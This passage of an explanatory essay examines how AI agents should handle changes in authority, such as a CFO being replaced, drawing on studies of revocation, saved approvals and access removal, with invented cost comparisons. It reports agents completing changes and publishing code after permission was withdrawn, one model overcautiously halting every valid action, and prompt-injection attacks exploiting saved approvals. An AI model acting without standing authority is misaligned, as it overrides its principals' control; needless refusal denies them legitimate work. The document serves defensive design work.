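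| Binding | Is this the same action that the approval names? | The payee, account and amount all match |
| Eligibility | May the agent still act by this route? | Nobody has cancelled the payment run |

Dana is no longer CFO on Monday, but the payment fails the second test only if the company requires the approver to still hold the office when the payment is made. Dana was CFO when she approved the invoice, and companies don't usually redo every decision of a departing executive. If she retired, the company probably wants the supplier paid on time. If the board dismissed her for suspected fraud, it probably wants someone to look at the invoice again. The software can enforce either policy, but only if the company has written it down.

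The five parts must also belong to the same approval. Suppose Dana approves an invoice, and the supplier then sends a corrected version. Lee approves the corrected version but withdraws that approval an hour later, while Dana's approval of the original still stands. A badly written program might check separately whether any approval still stands and whether any approval refers to the current version. Dana's approval passes the first check and Lee's passes the second, so the program pays, although no standing approval covers the corrected invoice.

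Santos-Grueiro calls this error evidence pooling. To prevent it, each piece of evidence carries the identifier of the justification it belongs to, and the software accepts only a complete set with the same identifier. If Lee had left the second approval in place, the payment could go ahead on that approval alone. A computer-checked proof confirms that the rule prevents pooling, provided the people and systems issuing the evidence are honest and never reuse an identifier. Santos-Grueiro found pooling only in cases constructed for the purpose, so it may be rare in practice.

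The service that makes a change must check the authority and apply the change in a single step that nothing can interrupt. In one experiment, one service held the approvals and another held the records they applied to. Software that reread the approval just before changing a record stopped every change whose approval was already gone, but let through every change whose approval disappeared between the rereading and the write.

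### What agents did when their authority changed

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models notice when they have lost authority without such a service. Five models worked on 18 tasks that each ended in a lasting change to a record or another resource. Their instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The model got no signal in some runs and a factual notice in others. In a third set, it could call a tool to check the current status.

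Each model faced 36 changes under each of these arrangements. The table gives the number of runs in which each model completed the task without authority.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which it used the tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
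| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's service refused many of its requests under a cybersecurity rule, so its figures cover only the runs it answered.

The results without a signal are not as bad for the models as they look, because in 22 of the 36 cases the agent could not have discovered the change, and anyone who finished the task would have done so without authority. In the other 14, the agent could have discovered it with the ordinary tools for reading records, but GPT still went ahead in 8 of those cases and Gemma in 13.

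A notice reduced unauthorised completions for every model, from 34 to 10 for Gemma and from 25 to 1 for GPT. Qwen improved less, mainly because in 12 of its 15 failures it had sent the change together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive.

The status tool helped only when a model used it. GPT used it in 34 runs, and its unauthorised completions fell from 25 to 2. Sonnet used it in 12 runs, and its unauthorised completions fell only from 30 to 22. A company that gives its payments agent a tool for looking up the current CFO can't assume the agent will use it. The company can instead have ordinary software run the lookup before every payment.

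These experiments changed approvals and the state of resources, but they did not replace one named office-holder with another, so we can only infer that an agent would behave similarly when Lee succeeds Dana. The tasks were also artificial, and each model did each task only once per condition.

Warnings can also make a model too cautious. In a simpler test, the models were given a record of whether a planned action was still valid and had to go ahead or stop. GPT went ahead with only 4 of 215 invalid actions, but it also stopped all 54 valid ones. Its stated reason was that it needed to check again, which the test didn't allow.

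### Finished work without permission

Checking only whether a task was completed can miss an agent that acted without permission. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, an established test of agents, and withdrew permission just before the agent was due to change the customer's record. Every model except Qwen made the change in all three tasks. Those models still received full marks because the official scoring compares only the final database with the expected one. A company that judges its agent by the number of invoices paid would miss the same mistake.

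In a more realistic example, agents fixed two software bugs, tested the repairs and tried to publish them. After the agents had read the approval, Santos-Grueiro silently withdrew permission to publish to the live version of the software. One publishing service checked only that the code it was replacing hadn't changed. GPT, Fable and Sonnet published all 12 of their repairs through it without permission, and every repair passed its tests.

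A second service checked the permission as it published. It accepted all 12 repairs that still had permission and refused every one that had lost it. When permission had been silently withdrawn, the three models responded to the refusal by publishing to a separately approved test area in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. The instructions had told them about this alternative, so the result doesn't show that they would find one on their own. None of them checked whether they still had permission before first trying to publish. Qwen and Gemma rarely reached the publishing step, even with permission.

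In LangChain, a person can approve an action that the agent has already requested, and the software then carries it out without giving the model another turn to check it. Santos-Grueiro changed the relevant records between the request and its execution, and all 28 affected actions went through. With the check added, the software blocked all 28.

### The cost of checking late

The check is fast. Compared with a simpler authorisation check, Santos-Grueiro's version added between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds to the decision to admit an action, and less than a millisecond on average to the whole process, which took around 50 milliseconds. Even the whole process would be too short for anyone waiting on a payment to notice.

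Checking the role again is harder when one organisation or system holds the approval and another carries out the action. A company's approval system can't normally lock a record at its bank, for example. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation. The approval system issues a short-lived, single-use pass for one exact action, and the receiving service uses up the pass in the same step that makes the change.

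A reservation can stay valid for a short time after someone withdraws the approval behind it. If the reservation for Dana's invoice lasts ten minutes, the payment can still go out up to ten minutes after she loses her authority. A shorter limit reduces that risk but causes more legitimate actions to fail. In one setup with sixteen programs working at once, almost nothing finished within a tenth of a second. When a reservation for a monthly invoice expires, the company has to do little more than request another, so it can use a short limit.

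Requests can also fail because another request succeeded first. When sixteen programs tried to change the same record, one succeeded, and the other fifteen were refused because their passes were for a version that no longer existed. The refusals were correct, but each of the fifteen programs would have had to start again with the new version.

### Permissions that outlast their task

Some agents save an approval so that they don't have to ask again. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined eight coding agents and found that four (Codex, Gemini CLI, Goose and OpenCode) turn a user's approval into a rule for later actions. The researchers call the permission that remains after its original purpose has gone "residual authority".

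Broader rules leave fewer actions that need approval. Goose's rules cover a whole tool, so after one ordinary task they would have let through every later action in the test that otherwise needed approval. After 64 tasks, Gemini CLI's rules would have let through 84% of such actions, Codex's 12% and OpenCode's 11%.

The researchers then tested whether an attacker could exploit this. They used 508 cases from AgentDojo, a test that hides instructions to do harm in material an agent reads, and ran six models with software that imitated the agents' approval rules. An attack counted as successful only if it did harm without a new request for approval, so none succeeded when there were no saved approvals. After 64 harmless tasks, with rules as broad as Goose's, attacks succeeded in 35.1% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 27.9% for GPT-4.1. The rate stayed at zero for Claude Sonnet 5, which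 almost never attempted the harmful action.

As approvals accumulated, the saved rules stopped fewer of the models' harmful attempts, though the models were no more likely to attempt harm. A real user might also have approved some of the requests, so the increase from zero probably overstates what a fresh prompt would prevent.

Zhang and colleagues also tested three real products, Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose, on 55 cases. They kept an approved command the same but changed something around it, such as the program it would run. Saved approvals raised the success rate of these attacks by 24.9 percentage points on average.

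Limiting each saved approval to the exact resource cut the highest attack success rate in the AgentDojo cases from 35.1% to 3.9%. Tying each approval to one task reduced it to zero, but users have to approve the same action again whenever a new task needs it. Zhang and colleagues suggest saving the relevant circumstances with the approval and asking again only if those circumstances change.

An office agent can build up the same kind of authority. Suppose Dana once clicked "always pay this supplier". If the agent saved only the supplier's name, the rule still applies after she stops being CFO and covers a new bank account she never saw. The saved rule should include the account, a maximum amount and the role in which she approved it.

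### Stopping work that is already under way

A last-minute check protects only the services that perform it, and a long-running agent may already have passed work to other agents, left messages in queues or scheduled jobs with outside companies. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why none of the usual ways of stopping an agent is enough by itself. A service can acknowledge a cancellation but continue a job it has already accepted. Closing the agent's program doesn't recall its messages, and cancelling its login may not stop a payment that another system has already prepared.

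They propose two steps. The company first makes a cut, after which nobody can issue or enlarge permissions that rest on the withdrawn authority. Each service that can act then sets up a fence, which rejects any later action under that authority. If Dana's authority ended on Sunday, the cut would stop her agent from delegating further payments, and the fence at the payment service would reject those already waiting.

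Zhu and Wang tried this in 17 small tests. A job already under way still took effect in the two tests where they only cancelled the task, and in a third where they made the cut without a fence. It did not take effect in the two tests with both a cut and a fence, or when the system restarted or another program tried to use an old copy of the records. All the tests ran on local software with no real outside services, so they show that the mechanism works under the stated conditions, but not that banks or software vendors support it.

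The company must also account for messages in transit, because two services can each correctly report that they have no work waiting while a message is travelling between them. Zhu and Wang match every message sent with a record of what happened to it. If a service can't show what it has done, they classify its status as unknown, however long the company has waited.

The treasurer may have independently approved some of the work that Dana authorised, so stopping all of it would go too far. Zhu and Wang let the separately approved work continue, as *VERA* (2026) does, but they require the software first to check that the other approval is enough and formally switch the work to it. Deleting Dana's name from the record doesn't meet this requirement.

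The company needs more than a list of who has access today to decide what may continue. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that schedules a data export before the organisation withdraws the authority of the agent's manager. The export must stop if the agent's permission came only through the manager, but it may proceed if the organisation had also given the agent permission directly. Before the withdrawal, a list of current permissions would look the same in both cases.

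The number of such hidden differences grows quickly as people or agents are added. With ten besides the company itself, at least 2⁴⁵ arrangements of grants, about 35 trillion, can give everyone the same access now but lead to different results after later withdrawals. Forty-five yes-or-no facts are enough to tell these arrangements apart, so a record of who granted what takes little storage.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether models could work out the answer. They used 16 pairs of cases that looked the same but required opposite decisions, and counted a pair only if the model got both right. With a short extract from the history, four models got between zero and two pairs right. They got 15 or 16 when trusted software also supplied the current decision, which suggests that the software that keeps the records should make the decision and give the model the result. The low scores don't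 show that models reason badly from complete records, because a short extract can omit the grant that matters.

### When a permission should end by itself

Someone has to remember to withdraw a permission unless it specifies when it ends. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, ask which changes a permission should survive. They propose that whoever grants a permission should set two separate limits, a list of the kinds of change that leave it valid and a ceiling on what the agent may ever do under it. An unlisted change suspends the permission even if the agent's next action is well below the ceiling.

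They describe six kinds of change to watch for:

- the model, its instructions or its memory
- its tools and credentials
- the other agents it delegates to
- the stage of the task, for example from drafting a message to sending it
- the outside material that influences its behaviour
- the safeguards around it

An agent's good record may justify letting it use more of what the ceiling allows, but the record can't raise the ceiling. Otherwise, the agent could help produce the evidence for its own promotion.

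The list doesn't include a change in the person who gave the permission, but a company could add one. It might let the payments agent keep its authority through an ordinary software update but suspend that authority when the CFO changes, until Lee renews it, just as Lee would have to renew a delegation that Dana had signed. Zhang and Zhang offer a formal model without measurements, so we can't tell from it how often such a rule would prevent harm or interrupt honest work.

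### What a fresh check cannot fix

Checking the role before sending can keep next Friday's cash report from Dana, but it can't retrieve the one she received last Friday. Santos-Grueiro excludes information that an agent has already disclosed, and Zhu and Wang likewise don't claim to undo effects that came before the fence. For a report, the moment of action is when someone gets to read it. A company can therefore keep the report on its own system and send the CFO a link, so that the system checks the reader's role each time someone opens it. Dana then couldn't open reports she hadn't yet opened, but she would still have any copies she had saved.

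Checking a role again just before acting keeps an agent from using an outdated answer, but it doesn't protect against a false directory entry. If an attacker has changed the directory, the agent picks up the false entry sooner. Suppose Lee is the CFO, and an agent looks up the CFO every Monday and uses the answer all week. An attacker changes the entry on Thursday, and an administrator corrects it on Saturday. The agent sends Friday's report to Lee if it relies on Monday's lookup, but to the attacker if it checks again just before sending. Checking again would have helped if the Thursday change had been Lee replacing Dana as CFO, because an agent relying on Monday's lookup would have leaked the report to Dana.

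The agent can't tell these two cases apart by reading the same entry more often. Treating removal and appointment as separate changes also helps here. If Friday's lookup no longer shows Monday's CFO, the agent can hold the report during the cooling-off period. In the tampered case, Lee's report would arrive a few days late and the attacker would get nothing.

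## Weighing the risks of following the role against following the person

An agent that reads only the directory can't tell whether a new name under "CFO" means Lee has arrived or an attacker has edited the entry. The company has to decide in advance whether it would rather risk the agent obeying an impostor or a former CFO. The choice depends partly on how often executives leave and how long companies take to revoke their access. Both have been measured to some extent.

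### The case for following the role

The argument for having an agent follow the role is that when organisations name an office, they mean whoever holds it, that the holder is certain to change, and that attacks are rare. If all three are true, the agent will nearly always serve the right person.

Most standing instructions refer to the office, but some exceptions are less obvious than the refund for Dana's flight. A board may let Dana approve payments of up to $500,000 because she has done the job well for years, and might give a newcomer a lower limit. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026), a proposal for dividing responsibility between people and software agents, allows either a person or an official role to answer for the remaining risk in a piece of software, if that person or role has the formal authority to accept it.

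CFO turnover is well documented. Estrada (2026), in *CFO turnover at America’s largest companies is on pace to hit 18.3%*, reports the search firm Crist Kolder's 2026 projection for 665 companies, compared with a ten-year average of 16%. *When the Stakes Rise*, by the search firm Russell Reynolds Associates, counts 106 new CFOs at S&P 500 companies in 2025, or about 21%.

But a company often knows about a change long before it happens. AT&T made Jennifer Biry deputy CFO in July 2026, almost six months before she was due to take over. That leaves plenty of time to rewrite an agent's instructions, though someone still has to remember that they exist. Other companies get no such notice, as when Aon replaced its CFO with immediate effect in August. Only 16% of CFOs told Russell Reynolds that their organisation actively plans for succession.

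It is harder to show that attacks are rare, because nobody has counted false role changes and some go unnoticed. Even if attacks are rare, that is a reason to follow the role only if each one does limited damage, and a stranger who can approve payments may do a great deal.

### The case for following the person

The argument for occupant-tracking is that the company decided to trust Dana herself, after interviewing her and working with her. If the agent keeps her as its fixed recipient, no impostor can replace her, and any leak after she leaves will usually be small.

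The company trusted Dana with a CFO's information and powers only while she was CFO. That trust doesn't pass automatically to Lee, which gives the agent good reason to check Lee before obeying, but not to keep obeying Dana.

A fixed recipient does keep out an attacker who edits the directory, but not one who poses as Dana or takes over her account.

Some audits support the claim that leaks are usually small. According to the news site MeriTalk, 23 of 52 people who left the US tax service in 2025 kept access to a programme for using personal devices, but officials gave auditors evidence that none of the 23 had entered the network after leaving. The US Federal Trade Commission inspector general's *Audit of the FTC’s Controls Over the Offboarding Process* (2025) found that some of 20 leavers had kept accounts too long, but found no resulting security incident.

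These people had to log in to learn anything, but the agent sends Dana the report every Friday even if she does nothing. She would have to use leftover authority deliberately, so the audits are better evidence about that authority than about leaked reports. The exceptions can also be severe, as the deletions at Opexus were.

### Asking at every change

The agent could also avoid choosing between the role and the person by pausing its work whenever the role seems to pass to someone else and checking with whoever gave the instruction.

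The instructor can best say whether the instruction meant the role or the person, and could settle that once, when writing it. But the agent has to check who holds the role each time it acts on the instruction, and by then the instructor may have left or may know no more than the directory shows.

Answering one question every five years takes almost no effort, but a large company might have 10,000 standing instructions that name roles. If those roles also change hands every five years, like the CFO's, its agents will ask 2,000 questions a year, or about eight every working day, and people will probably start approving them without reading them. The company could instead ask once per role change and apply the answer to every instruction that names the role, though a wrong answer would affect all of them.

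*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes expiry dates for delegations from a human owner to an agent. A delegation would then end even if the agent didn't notice a change. If the company renewed each delegation monthly, Dana's authority would outlast her job by about 15 days on average, assuming she was equally likely to leave on any day of the month. Monthly renewal would also mean asking for approval 60 times as often as if the company asked only when the CFO changed.

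### A comparison with invented figures

The table compares expected yearly losses. All the inputs are invented.

| Policy | Calculation | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Role-tracking without safeguards | 0.02 false changes × $1 million | $20,000 |
| Occupant-tracking | 0.2 transitions × 30 days × $2,000 a day | $12,000 |
| Asking the instructor | 0.2 transitions × 2 days × $1,000 a day, plus 0.002 missed false changes × $1 million | $2,400 |
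| Role-tracking with a well-watched wait | The waiting-time formula, if people notice a false change within a day on average | About $1,120 |

The figure for asking assumes that an answer takes two days and that the instructor wrongly confirms one false change in ten.

Occupant-tracking beats unguarded role-tracking by a fairly small margin. Role-tracking does better if the leak lasts more than 50 days or costs more than about $3,300 a day, or if a false change costs less than $600,000 or happens less often than once in 83 years.

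Waiting has a much larger advantage when people watch closely for false changes. Occupant-tracking does better only if the company cuts Dana off within 2.8 days, or if people take more than about 25 days on average to notice a false change.

The comparison leaves out a cost on each side. An occupant-tracking agent also ignores Lee. If each day that Lee's work is held up costs $1,000, a 30-day delay would raise the agent's yearly loss to $18,000. The role-tracking figures assume that someone updates the directory on the day Dana leaves. If the update takes ten days, the role-tracking agent leaks to her in the meantime, which adds $4,000 a year.

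### What records of turnover and access removal suggest

The invented rate of 0.2 transitions a year is close to the 18.3% projected for large American companies, but it would be too high for chief executives. According to the Journal of Accountancy, Crist Kolder's sample had one chief executive change for every 8.5 companies in 2025, which is about 12%.

Interim appointments can add transitions, and Fortune (2026) reports that such appointments are at an all-time high among CFOs. When Pfizer's CFO left in August, an interim took over while the company searched for a successor. If someone updates an agent for the interim but forgets to update it again when the successor starts, the agent will leak information to the interim.

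The evidence on how long leavers keep their access varies much more:

- In a survey from the Covid period reported by Security Magazine, half of organisations took three days or longer to remove access.
- An older survey by the login company OneLogin, reported by eWeek, found that 20% of companies took more than a month.
- Nextgov's *Cracks in ICE’s access controls increase agency cyber risk, watchdog finds* (2023) describes an audit of the US immigration enforcement agency. Of 190 leavers, 159 had access after their last day, and 25 accounts were still open at least 45 days later.
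- At USCIS, the agency that handles immigration applications, 48 leavers kept access for at least 22 days, according to HSToday.
- At the Federal Trade Commission, 5 of 13 accounts for a legal research service and 1 of 3 for court records closed late, by 8 to 59 days.

Companies may also overestimate how quickly they can remove access. In a survey by the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, and the access-control company HID, 94% of organisations were confident they could remove all access within 24 hours, but 35% had experienced delays or failures in the past two years.

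The expected loss depends on the average delay. None of these sources gives that average, but the immigration enforcement audit allows a minimum estimate. If those 25 accounts stayed open for exactly 45 days and all the others closed on time, the average would be about six days per leaver. The next table uses 0.183 transitions a year and the same invented $2,000 a day.

| Days until the leak stops | Basis | Yearly loss from occupant-tracking |
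|---|---|---|
| 3 | Half of organisations took at least this long (Security Magazine) | $1,100 |
| 6 | Lowest average that fits the immigration audit (Nextgov) | $2,200 |
| 30 | Invented | $11,000 |
| 59 | Longest delay in the trade commission's sample (FTC OIG) | $21,600 |

Unguarded role-tracking still costs $20,000, because its cost doesn't depend on turnover, and the closely monitored waiting period costs about $1,040. So a company that removes departing employees' access in three days would lose about as much with occupant-tracking as with the waiting period. If removing access takes 59 days, occupant-tracking becomes the worst choice.

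Removing someone's access is also only a rough substitute for correcting an agent. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns that after a company disables a leaver's main account, AI integrations may still have access to data and external file shares may stay open, as Dana's shared folder did. But Lee might ask within a week why no cash report has come, and that would end the leak sooner than any procedure for leavers.

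### Reports and payments separately

The totals combine the harm from leaked reports with the harm from unauthorized payments, and the better policy may differ between the two. Suppose that $50,000 of the loss from a false CFO comes from the reports he reads and $950,000 from the payments he approves. Suppose also that leaking reports to Dana costs $1,500 a day, while her remaining power to approve payments costs an average of $500 a day, because former CFOs seldom abuse it. These figures, also invented, add up to the earlier totals.

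| | Role-tracking without safeguards | Occupant-tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | $1,000 | $9,000 |
| Payments | $19,000 | $3,000 |
| Total | $20,000 | $12,000 |

Role-tracking is better for the reports and occupant-tracking for the payments. Using each this way would cost $4,000 a year, a third of the cost of occupant-tracking alone. Lee still couldn't approve payments for 30 days, and counting that delay raises the occupant-tracking figure for payments from $3,000 to $9,000, which is still less than half the figure for role-tracking.

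A different report could change the result. If it contained plans for a takeover, letting an impostor read it even once might harm the company more than losing any payment, and the company should protect the report as carefully as its money.

### A mixed policy

A company doesn't have to accept the weaknesses of either policy. It can give its agent three rules:

1. Stop serving the former occupant as soon as someone with the authority to do so reports that she has left the role.
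2. Start serving the successor only after confirming the appointment and completing a well-watched wait.
3. Release a payment only if the approver currently holds the role and the approval comes from an account already confirmed as that person's.

The third rule stops an attacker who puts his own name in the directory, because nobody has confirmed his account. It also stops anyone using Dana's old login, because she no longer holds the role. It doesn't stop someone who takes over Lee's account or manipulates an appointment, since both requirements are then met. It also gives little protection if one HR record supplies both the name and the account.

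*Artificial Id* (2026), a paper on agents that choose their own next steps under a standing delegation, argues that having a user's credential doesn't prove that the user authorised a particular action. It recommends recording which delegation covered the action, which agent and tool carried it out, and what changed. If the payments agent also recorded the role in which Dana approved each invoice, the company could find the invoices to review after a dismissal.

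With the invented figures, the mixed policy costs about $1,800 a year. The wait accounts for $1,120 of that. If the company takes a day to report each departure, the leak adds $400. If one false report of a departure every ten years halts the CFO's work for three days, that adds $300.

The policy depends most on someone reporting the departure promptly, and many organisations do this badly. All 20 cases in the trade commission's audit still had an unfinished task, and nobody was responsible for the whole process. For *You go now! No trouble!*, Detsika, Jagusch and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals who manage departures. They also reviewed the main security standards and found that these give limited practical guidance. A company could make one person responsible for telling its agents about every departure.

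That person also has to report people who leave a role but stay with the company. Aon's former CFO is due to remain as an adviser for a year, so closing his accounts would be wrong. *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP’s IT Access Control* (Jamison, 2026) describes an audit of the US border agency in which 17% of employees who moved to new positions kept access they no longer needed.

Waiting to serve Lee may do less harm than it seems. In the survey reported by Security Magazine, 72% of companies took a week or longer to give a typical worker the access he needed. But a firm of five people may not have two suitable officers to approve urgent payments during the wait, so its owner may have to approve them personally.

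### What the averages leave out

The model holds the number of attacks fixed, but attackers respond to policies. If unguarded role-tracking became common, more attackers would learn to alter directories. With five times as many false changes, unguarded role-tracking would lose $100,000 a year, while a wait of 4.6 days would keep the loss to about $1,900. Attackers would adapt to the wait too, for example by striking just before a holiday.

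An average loss also doesn't show the risk of a single loss that a company can't survive. With 0.02 false changes a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 18%. If a $1 million loss would bankrupt the company, unguarded role-tracking is much worse than its average suggests. The well-watched wait reduces the chance from 18% to about 0.2%. The same company could probably absorb the $60,000 that a 30-day leak to Dana costs in the example.

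The $2,000 a day covers only the company's losses, but leaks can also harm other people, since the material may concern the company's customers, as it did at Cash App. If a leak to Dana cost outsiders another $3,000 a day, occupant-tracking would cost $30,000 a year in total, more than unguarded role-tracking. Role-tracking can also hurt outsiders, for example when private messages meant for Dana reach Lee.

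Finally, an attacker can exploit occupant-tracking by taking over a former occupant's account. In the audit of the border agency, a fifth of the sampled employee accounts stayed open too long after people left. FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities* reports that any of the agency's more than 76,000 network users could change passwords and take over accounts with access to sensitive data. At a company with the same weaknesses, an attacker could use Dana's account to read the cash report and approve payments, and an occupant-tracking agent would treat him as Dana.

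If this happened after just 4% of transitions and cost $1 million each time, it would add $8,000 a year to the cost of occupant-tracking, making it as expensive as unguarded role-tracking. The theft might also take longer to discover than one from a current CFO's account, because Dana no longer reads that mailbox and Lee has no reason to.
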